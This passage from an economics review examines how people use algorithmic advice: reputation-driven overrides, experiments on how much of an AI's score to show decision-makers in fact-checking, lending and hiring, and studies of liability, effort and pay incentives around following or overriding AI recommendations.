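where $v_H$, $v_A$ and $v_L$ are the accuracies of the skilled worker, the algorithm and the unskilled worker. Reputation thus removes nearly four-fifths of the five points that the algorithm could have added. Skilled workers override it in 34% of all cases and unskilled ones in 36%, so a manager can't identify the skilled workers by how often they override. She has to look at how often their overrides are right, which is 79% of the time for skilled workers and 39% for unskilled ones.

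A better algorithm makes unskilled workers more willing to follow it. Weitzner gives two reasons. An override is more likely to be wrong, and it does less to make a worker look skilled because skilled workers also override less often. But the worker and the algorithm together may still perform worse than the algorithm alone.

| | Algorithm right 70% of the time | Algorithm right 85% of the time |
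|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which unskilled workers follow it | 22% | 54% |
| Forecasts right in equilibrium | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| Forecasts right with efficient use | 80% | 87.5% |

With the 85%-accurate algorithm, the firm would get better forecasts by ignoring its workers. In Weitzner's own example, the accuracies are 55%, 60% and 62%. Unskilled workers override the algorithm almost every time they disagree with it, and the team is right 58.5% of the time.

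The remedies have drawbacks. If only the worker saw the algorithm's prediction, the manager could not tell when the worker overrode it. But the people who maintain the software will want to see its output, and the firm would find it harder to learn who is skilled. If the worker had to forecast before seeing the prediction, he would report his own signal honestly, but accuracy would fall back to 75%. A long contract with a fixed wage would remove the worker's worry about reputation, though it might mainly attract unskilled workers. The problem matters less when a worker makes many forecasts, because the manager soon learns how skilled the worker is.

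In Weitzner's model, the manager sees the outcome whatever the worker does. This fits a forecast of next quarter's cash flow but not bail, where no one sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who wanted to show independence could do so most safely by detaining people the algorithm recommends releasing, because no one could see whether a given detention was a mistake. Overrides meant to build a reputation might therefore lean towards the safe action.

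*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a doctor's reputation without assuming that outcomes are visible. A doctor may disagree with an AI because she overlooked something or because she interprets the same findings differently. In the model, accepting the AI's correction of an oversight does not harm her reputation. When the disagreement is over interpretation, a highly skilled doctor trusts her own view, so a less skilled doctor imitates her by rejecting good advice.

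Li and colleagues find that hiding the AI's reasons can improve decisions. If doctors see only a recommendation, it might rest on something they missed, and that possibility can persuade even skilled doctors to follow it. Less skilled doctors can then follow the AI without revealing their lack of skill. Hiding the reasons also removes useful information, so it raises average accuracy only if skilled doctors are rare enough. Letting doctors consult the AI privately can also improve decisions. Revealing the correct diagnosis afterwards can too, unless less skilled doctors care so much about their reputations that they would imitate skilled ones anyway.

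### What happens when an employer can see who follows the algorithm

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether visibility itself changes behaviour by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The workers chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human-resources specialist would score them, and a better score raised their chance of a second job at double the pay.

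The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Showing her this reduced switching from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good records on the platform made no difference. Even workers whose reliance was hidden would have done better to accept every recommendation, so reputation explains only part of the reluctance to follow the AI.

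In Almog's model of this behaviour, the worker has a threshold like the judge's under a penalty, but here the penalty is for following the algorithm. A worker who wanted only to be accurate would switch to the AI's answer whenever his confidence in his own was below the AI's confidence, $\kappa$. If an evaluator penalises each switch as much as a loss of $\lambda$ in accuracy, he switches only when his confidence is below $\kappa - \lambda$.

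Some of the workers later rated others' profiles, and their pay depended on picking accurate partners. They penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, so $\lambda$ is about one third. With $\kappa = 85\%$, a worker who expected to be rated this way would keep any answer he was more than about 52% sure of. Real workers reacted much less strongly.

The experiment supports Weitzner's premise that people expect to look worse if they follow an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they were imitating more skilled colleagues. When workers could choose a line for their public feedback, those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to ask for praise of their confidence in their own judgement. Pay isn't the only motive, since people in Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), still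 followed the AI less when others could see it, even though making a good impression earned them no money.

### Forces that push in opposite directions

Penalties for mistaken overrides make people follow an algorithm too often. So does the effort of checking its advice, as in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Concern for reputation makes people follow it too little. An adherence rate could therefore look sensible even though some people save effort by accepting bad advice and others try to look clever by rejecting good advice.

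An employer could try to separate these motives by changing one condition at a time. If she stopped looking at who overrides the algorithm, people worried about seeming unskilled would follow it more, while people afraid of blame would follow it less. If she made the algorithm's advice quicker to check, people who had been saving effort would find more of its errors.

A penalty for mistaken overrides can even prevent the overrides that reputation causes. In the earlier example with Weitzner's workers, the unskilled are right 60% of the time, the skilled 90% and the algorithm 70%. A penalty of 1 equals the value to a worker of moving the manager's belief from certainly unskilled to certainly skilled. If the penalty is between about 1.1 and 4, efficient use of the algorithm becomes an equilibrium, and forecasts are right 80% of the time instead of 76.1%. Workers who disagree with the algorithm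 would be wrong 61% of the time if unskilled and 21% if skilled, so the penalty deters only the unskilled. Above 4, it would deter the skilled as well.

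## Experiments on how much of the algorithm's prediction to show

A designer can run an experiment to find out which messages lead to the best decisions, even though she often can't tell why people use her algorithm badly.

Earlier experiments were discouraging. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, they found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that required a decision. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and two co-authors reported an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and in some cases were more accurate without them, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring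 and Wolitzky, 2025).

Since then, researchers have started using theory, or data on how people respond, to decide what the algorithm shows, and then testing that decision on new participants.

### How accurate people are at each score

Agarwal and colleagues study tasks in which a person classifies something as true or false and both kinds of error are equally bad. An algorithm gives a calibrated probability $x$ that the answer is "true", and $V(x)$ is the probability that a person classifies correctly after seeing $x$. A machine acting on $x$ alone would be right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$, which is 80% when $x$ is either 20% or 80%.

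Here are three points on the curve, which they estimated from a fact-checking experiment.

| Score shown | People are right, $V(x)$ | A machine would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

The designer should let the machine decide about statements with scores of 24% or 81%, and leave those at 57% to people.

If people have to make every decision, she must still choose whether to show exact scores or merge some of them. Suppose half of the statements have a score of 24% and half have 81%. People who see these scores are right 76% of the time, the average of 73% and 79%. If she merges the two scores, everyone sees 52.5% and is right only about 63% of the time. Merging lowers accuracy because the curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If part of the curve bulged upwards instead,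 merging scores on either side of the bulge would raise accuracy.

In general, the designer chooses a distribution $G$ of displayed scores. The algorithm's own scores have a distribution $F$, which must be a mean-preserving spread of $G$, because she can remove information but can't add any. She maximises

$$\int W(x)\,dG(x), \qquad W(x) = \max\{V(x),\, x,\, 1-x\}.$$

The shape of $V$ then determines what to do:

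- **Disclose** the score where $V$ is convex and people are more accurate than the machine.
- **Automate** the decision where the machine is more accurate.
- **Pool** scores where $V$ bulges upwards. This might happen if clear scores made people stop investigating, or if people under-used extreme scores much more than moderate ones.

If the decision-maker is Bayesian, exerts a fixed amount of effort, and has information that is independent of the algorithm's given the truth, then $V$ is convex and never below the algorithm's accuracy. In that case, the designer should show every score and not automate any decisions.

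The method assumes that people's accuracy depends on a message only through the probability $x$ it implies, not through its wording or the spread of the scores behind it. This can hold even if people update their beliefs badly or work less when the score is clear, as long as these responses depend only on $x$.

Recommendation dependence can violate the first part, because a judge may hesitate to contradict the word "safe" but not an unlabelled number that means the same thing. The uniform example from earlier sections violates the second part. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge who knows that $M$ is exactly 1/2 never makes a mistake, while a judge who knows nothing about $M$ makes one a quarter of the time. The algorithm's information implies a 50% risk in both cases, so no single value of $V(0.5)$ fits both.

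When the assumption holds, the designer can predict the accuracy of any policy from data on people who saw every score, without knowing why they respond as they do.

### Five policies for checking facts

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as true or false. After cleaning the data, they had 41,969 statements, 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities, which the researchers then recalibrated.

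The participants were American adults from Prolific, an online research panel. They could search the web before answering and saw the correct answer afterwards. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone. But they did worse than the AI when its score was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At a score of 50%, where the AI alone would be right half the time, they were right 62% of the time. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's score was approximately convex, so the researchers predicted that the best policy would be to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people the score for the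 rest.

In September, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| What people saw | Did the AI decide the confident cases? | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Only the average score of the cases left to them | Yes | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The score | No | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| One of three average scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | No | 73.2% | 72.5% |
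| Only the overall share of true statements | No | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people contributed to accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. Also showing people the score added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

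When people decided every case, the method overestimated how much showing them the score would help. It predicted that accuracy would rise by 6.2 points, but it rose by 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, which violates their assumption. A joint test of the predictions gives a p-value of 0.01, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all the gaps between predicted and actual results. The errors were still too small to change which policies looked best.

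A simpler method, based only on how accurately people classified statements without any score, would have done worse. It would have predicted 61% accuracy for the lowest of the three average scores and 74% for the highest. The actual figures were 73% and 78%, because people who saw the score used it.

Xu's designer took decisions away from the judge because their values differed. These participants had the same aim as the designer, apart from the effort of checking. Automation helped because the participants gave the score too little weight relative to their own opinions.

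### Too much faith in themselves

There are two ways to give a score too little relative weight. A person may underrate the algorithm, or overrate himself. A simple model separates them. Let $s$ be the probability of "true" that a person would reach from his own information, and $p$ the probability he reports after seeing the score. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + c\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

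A Bayesian has $b = c = 1$ if true and false are equally likely beforehand and the two sources are independent given the truth. Agarwal and colleagues report weights for both the radiologists and the fact-checkers. The last two columns are new calculations from those weights for an AI score of 80%.

| | Weight on the AI, $b$ | Weight on himself, $c$ | Final belief if $s$ = 30% | Final belief if $s$ = 70% |
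|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 63% | 90% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% | 75% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% | 92% |

Radiologists and fact-checkers both wrongly favor their own judgment when it differs from the AI's prediction. When the two match, the radiologists remain too cautious, while the fact-checkers become slightly too sure.

Agarwal and colleagues used a more flexible model to estimate how much each bias mattered in the fact-checking experiment. Removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The participants' stated beliefs also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and the model assumes that everyone combines their own judgment with the AI's prediction in the same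 way.

They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments differed in their tasks as well as their participants. If it is right, better evidence of the AI's accuracy might help radiologists, but fact-checkers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

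When people decided every case, showing them the AI's score slightly reduced their effort. The share of statements for which they used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%, and the average time per statement fell from 48 seconds to 45. Their own information became noticeably worse only for statements the AI rated below 25%, where it would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Athey and colleagues showed that a firm might prefer a less reliable algorithm because it keeps people working, but that requires effort to fall much more than it did here.

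The designer could also ask people for their probability estimates and let a computer combine them with the AI's scores. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time. The best policy they tested was right 74.9% of the time without asking anyone for an estimate, so asking would have added only about 0.4 percentage points.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a better model

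If $V$ describes people and not the algorithm, the designer can estimate the effect of a new algorithm without new participants. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with internet access. They used 5,000 of the statements, so the figures for GPT-4o here differ slightly from those above.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
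| People decide every case and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people under the mixed policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this would improve accuracy by less than half a point. Most of these statements have scores near 33% or 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Requiring people to decide every case would have improved accuracy slightly with GPT-4o, but would reduce it by more than three points with Sol.

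These are predictions, because no participants have worked with Sol's scores. Sol can search the same web pages as the participants, so their information may overlap more with Sol's than it did with GPT-4o's. People might also learn to trust a model that is right so often. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels, so Sol's true accuracy is probably well above 86%. The small remaining contribution from people is hard to distinguish from label noise.

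### When a two-way message beats the full score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found that people can do better with less information. They recruited 149 American loan specialists, mostly through LinkedIn and Indeed, with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist reviewed simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, decided whether to approve them, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The specialists saw the size and terms of the loan, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. The AI had all of this information and more.

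After ten practice decisions, everyone made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

In the trial registered by Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, the message with a cut at 50% beat the full score by 4.0 percentage points and saved about three seconds per application. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced the advantage to 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly six points. The researchers had stated in advance that they expected this message to do best.

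A new example shows how less information can help. Suppose a loan officer thinks every applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, and his opinion contains no information beyond the AI's score. He averages the two numbers and lends if the average is at least 50%. Half of the applicants score 60% and the other half score 100%.

If he sees the scores, he estimates 45% for the first group and 65% for the second. He refuses the first group, which is right for only 40% of them, and lends to the second, which is always right, so he is right 70% of the time overall. If he knows only that the score is above 50%, he uses the average score of 80% and estimates 55%. He then lends to everyone and is right 80% of the time. In this example $V$ is 40% at a score of 60%, 80% at a score of 80% and 100% at a score of 100%, so the curve bulges upwards in the middle.

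Merging can also make decisions worse. An officer who put everyone's chance at 10% would raise his estimate to 45% after the merged message and refuse all the applicants. He would be right only 20% of the time, compared with 70% if he saw the scores. Whether merging helps on average depends on how many people are close enough to being persuaded.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew a biased officer's own opinion of an applicant, some yes-or-no message would always do better than the full score. The designer usually doesn't know that opinion. For this case, they show that a good cutoff is the score at which the AI would change its own decision, provided that small changes in the cutoff don't affect many officers' willingness to follow the message and that the officers who follow it are fairly typical. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this cutoff is 50%. With a 70% cutoff,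 an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying gets a "no", so even an officer who always follows the message makes avoidable mistakes.

As discussed in an earlier section, the best cutoff for an algorithm that makes the decision generally differs from the best cutoff for one that gives advice. That result depends on judges having useful information of their own. The loan specialists had none to add, so the best advice was to recommend the best decision.

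*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from coarsening predictions. Careful design does the least to correct a biased reader in the problems where information is most valuable to a Bayesian.

### Why the two results differ

The fact-checkers did no better with three average scores than with exact ones, but the loan specialists did clearly better with two messages. This is most likely because the two groups had different information. The fact-checkers could look things up, which GPT-4o could not do, and they were often right when they overruled an uncertain score. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so they gained from being nudged to agree with it. A Bayesian in their position would have followed the AI every time and been right 82% of the time.

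A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. They used their fact-checking data to find which design would be best if the designer only wanted people to follow the AI. It was a two-way message, as Dreyfuss and Hoong found for loans. Getting people to follow the AI also makes their answers as accurate as possible only when they have nothing to add to its prediction.

Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the overlap in information also means Agarwal and colleagues' assumption fails for the loan specialists. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's scores among false statements (0.20) and among true ones (0.13).

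Other differences between the two experiments could also explain their results. Dreyfuss and Hoong's messages began with "Yes" or "No", which sounds like a recommendation, whereas the fact-checkers saw only numbers. But the messages with cuts at 30% and 70% used the same words and did no better than the full score, so the wording alone can't explain the result. Also, only one of the two groups was made up of professionals. Neither experiment varied what people knew while holding the task fixed, which would be the cleanest test.

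Estimates of the benefit from tailoring the design to each person also differ. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving 45% of the specialists a different cut would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, though they only simulated this. Agarwal and colleagues predicted little benefit. When the specialists chose for themselves at the end of the experiment, 69 chose to see the full score, 45 chose a two-way message and 35 chose no AI.

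A designer could also decide separately for each case whether to show anything. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate how often people err on a given kind of case with and without extra information. If the error rates are 20% with it and 30% without, showing it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points. If the designer can show it only so often, she should choose the cases where it reduces errors most, and never one where it increases them. Poor estimates can make this policy worse than showing nothing, although the possible damage is limited.

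In two user studies, people did at least as well when this policy chose the cases as when they chose for themselves. The results also suggest that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it. If so, their accuracy depends on whether they asked for the advice as well as on the probability it implies.

### Recommending what people don't already know

The hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* deliberately gave the human and the algorithm different information. The model behind it, which comes from causal inference, gives each case three *potential decisions*: what the person would do after "hire", after "don't hire" and after no recommendation. If a recommendation never pushes anyone towards the opposite action, two variables describe all three decisions. $A$ is the person's decision without a recommendation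 (1 for hiring), and $C$ is 1 if the person complies with recommendations and 0 if they ignore them.

Let $\tau$ be the gain from hiring an applicant instead of not hiring, and let $R$ be the recommendation. The expected value of a rule is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(A)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(1-A)\,C\,\mathbf{1}\{R=1\}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\tau A\,C\,\mathbf{1}\{R=0\}\big].$$

The first term is the value of the decisions people would make without recommendations. The second adds the gains from applicants they hire only because of a recommendation, and the third subtracts the gains from applicants they reject only because of one. A recommendation adds no value if the person would have made the same choice without it.

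In the experiment, 1,083 subjects knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A rational person who knew only the role or only the personality type would have been right 76% of the time.

Of the applicants labelled type E, 60% were good, so an algorithm deciding alone would hire them. But subjects already knew to hire the engineers among them, and fewer than half of the others were good. The "complementary" rule therefore recommended against hiring anyone of type E and relied on subjects to overrule it for engineers.

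The table compares what people achieved with what they would have achieved by following every recommendation. The first column of percentages is a new calculation from the published data, using unassisted decisions wherever a rule gave no recommendation.

| Rule | If people always complied | What people achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the algorithm's own best decision | 76% | 76.2% |
| The same, but with no recommendation for two types | 75% | 78.8% |
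| Complementary | 72% | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but with no recommendation for two types | 71% | 80.1% |

The complementary rule produces worse decisions than the first rule but better advice. This is the difference between decision risk and communication risk that Andrews and Shapiro describe.

However, the experimenters designed it using their knowledge of what subjects could see. A real company might have records of managers' unassisted decisions and little else. The worst-case, or *maximin*, rule in an earlier section is for such a company. A more general version assumes that people are at least $\kappa$ times as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right. The earlier rule has $\kappa = 1$.

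With the hiring data, $\kappa = 1$ gives a rule that the experiment didn't test, which recommends hiring four of the types and makes no recommendation for the fifth. A new calculation from the published error rates gives the first rule in the table for $\kappa$ between about 1.3 and 4, and the complementary rule for somewhat higher values. The company's past records can't show which value is right, because they contain no responses to recommendations.

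It could learn more by assigning several rules at random and, for each type of applicant, keeping the recommendation that worked best. In the hiring experiment, this method selects the second rule in the table, although two other rules did better. The method assumes that people respond to a message the same way whichever rule produced it. If they did, the second rule should have been at least as good as the complementary one. It was 2.8 points worse, a gap of about two and a half standard errors, so the assumption is probably false.

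### Are people and algorithms better together?

Only one of these three experiments achieved complementarity when people made every decision.

| Experiment | People alone | Algorithm alone | People with the best advice tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking with GPT-4o | 68.9% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Loans | 67.8% | 82% | 73.8% |
| Hiring | 69.5% | 76% | 81.6% |

In the hiring game, subjects had a chart showing how role and personality determined which candidates were good, so they could see exactly when their own information should override the algorithm's prediction. The fact-checkers also had useful information, but they overestimated its value. They and GPT-4o achieved complementarity, meaning they did better together than either did alone, only when GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about by itself. The loan specialists couldn't have achieved complementarity under any policy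 because they had no useful information beyond the algorithm's prediction.

The newer experiments therefore help explain the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors rather than overturn it. They also show that the choice of message can make a difference of several points even when the algorithm stays the same.

### Small stakes and no liability

A mistake cost a fact-checker 35 cents and a loan specialist 10 cents. In the hiring game, a $2 bonus depended on one randomly chosen decision. Nobody had to defend an override to a supervisor or a court, so the experiments provide little evidence about recommendation dependence. Real lenders have more at stake, since those who sell loans to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as Dreyfuss and Hoong note, remain liable for loans that break the rules even if the companies' own software recommended approval.

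Liability could also change which message is best. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider and a decision-maker who share the losses from mistakes. The decision-maker can pay to review a case more closely, so the provider chooses advice partly to influence when he does. The provider may give the same message about cases that call for opposite actions, so that the decision-maker reviews them all. The fact-checkers' web searches were a mild form of review, but the fact-checkers did not share their losses with anyone.

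The fact-checkers and the subjects in the hiring game were ordinary members of an online panel. The loan specialists were professionals, but their decisions were hypothetical, and they worked from a few facts, without documents or an interview.

Courts would also struggle to estimate $V$ for themselves. In all three experiments, the researchers had a label for every case, whatever the participant chose, and counted both kinds of error equally. Dreyfuss and Hoong had every label only because they used applications that Home Credit had already approved. A court's data are selectively labelled, so the court can't directly measure how accurate its judges are at each score.

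## Experiments on liability, effort and bonuses

The fact-checkers and loan specialists risked little by overriding an algorithm and stood to gain little by working harder. Other researchers have tested whether people punish mistaken overrides, and how far pay or the algorithm's quality changes the care decision-makers take.

### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

In the penalty model, a decision-maker suffers an extra loss, $\Delta_{II}$, if he takes the risky action against advice and is wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues looked for such a loss in the judgements of mock jurors (*NEJM AI*, June 2025). In one case, a radiologist misses a bleed on a brain scan. The more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for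 radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warned that this could leave a radiologist in a worse legal position than having no AI would. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI.

The safe action here is to report a possible bleed, so that the patient doesn't get t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse. The risky action is to report no bleed. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI flagged has wrongly overridden a "safe" recommendation, and $\Delta_{II}$ is the penalty for this mistake. If the AI missed the bleed too, the radiologist has made an ordinary Type II error. The difference between the jurors' reactions is therefore evidence that $\Delta_{II}$ is above zero. It isn't evidence about $\Delta_I$, the penalty for reporting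 a bleed that the AI had correctly ruled out, which denies t-PA to a patient who needed it.

Jurors were more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense if jurors otherwise assume a warning is nearly always right. Suppose 5% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the scans without one. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 45 with a bleed and 95 without, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. A radiologist who dismisses a warning looks much less careless to someone who knows this.

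A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. All 282 participants, acting as jurors, read that the radiologist had overridden a correct warning from the AI and that the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the 142 participants given the single-read version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) given the double-read version.

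The mistake was the same in both versions, so the penalty depends partly on how the decision-maker reached his decision. Jurors may have given him credit for looking twice or for forming his own opinion before seeing the AI's, but the experiment can't separate these reasons. It also had no version in which the AI missed the bleed, so it can't show how much of the penalty remained after a double read.

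### Contradicting the algorithm and contradicting custom

An algorithm may recommend departing from normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

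In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and added two German samples. German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter there as jurors' do in America. The last two rows of the table are new calculations comparing doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support.

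| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI advised standard dose, doctor rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI advised unusual dose, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI advised unusual dose, doctor rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Penalty for contradicting the AI, standard dose given | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
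| Penalty for contradicting the AI, unusual dose given | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

(The paper gives one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, a misprint for 6.07.)

In both American samples, contradicting the AI lowered a doctor's rating by the same amount whichever dose he gave. This suggests that people are willing to punish either kind of mistaken override once they can see the harm. If $\Delta_I$ is close to zero in practice, it may be because needless caution seldom produces a visible victim.

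Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding has held up over time. The pattern is the same, but the penalty in the American samples shrank by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2023, too large a change to be chance. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may differ in some other way. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants.

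Rejecting the AI's advice also hurt a doctor's rating more when the advice matched normal practice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting its advice lowered an American doctor's rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. When it recommended the unusual dose, the drops were only 0.54 and 0.13, because a doctor who rejected the advice was still following normal practice. To predict over-adherence, a designer therefore needs to know how often her algorithm recommends what people would have done anyway.

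### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Athey and colleagues predicted that people would work less when they had a more reliable algorithm. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of this prediction, and it adds a simple model. A person gains 1 from a correct decision and can guarantee one by making an effort, which reduces his payoff by $C$. He makes the effort unless the algorithm gives him a chance above $1-C$ of being right without it. If $C$ is 0.2 and the algorithm has a 75% chance of being right in every case, he always makes the effort and is always right. If that chance rises to 85%, he never makes the effort, and his accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

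Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters one of three algorithms or none, and told them how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

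The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. They leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% one, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. There is no clear evidence that they opened more sections of each application. The evidence that they made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were, the advantage of the group with the 75% algorithm is borderline significant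 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

The better algorithm also didn't clearly make recruiters less careful than they would have been alone. They spent about as long on each application with the 85% algorithm as with no algorithm, while the weaker algorithm slowed them down. They may have used the extra time to investigate more, as the theory predicts, or to decide whether to believe advice they didn't trust.

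The adherence figures are also puzzling. People followed the weaker algorithm 53% of the time and were right 75.4% of the time. If the algorithm was right about 75% of the applications that counted, they would have had to catch about 95% of its errors while rejecting almost a third of its correct advice. That is hard to believe of people who are right 72% of the time on their own, so the paper's measure of following the AI may not mean exactly what it appears to.

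Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the firm would have done best to ignore its recruiters, since the 85% algorithm alone would have outperformed every recruiter group except the one with near-perfect advice. Even that group rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they were almost always right. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the algorithms differed in wording as well as percentage. The better one was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one to have performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

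The experiment is reasonable evidence that an algorithm's described quality affects how long people deliberate, but poor evidence that a firm should buy a worse algorithm. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, but in this task recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, slightly less often than the weaker algorithm.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

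A firm that worries about people accepting advice too readily could pay them to think. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem himself at an effort cost of $\lambda$. He gains $\gamma$ if the final answer is right and loses $\beta$ if it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and he would be right with probability $P_H$, he accepts its answer when

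$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

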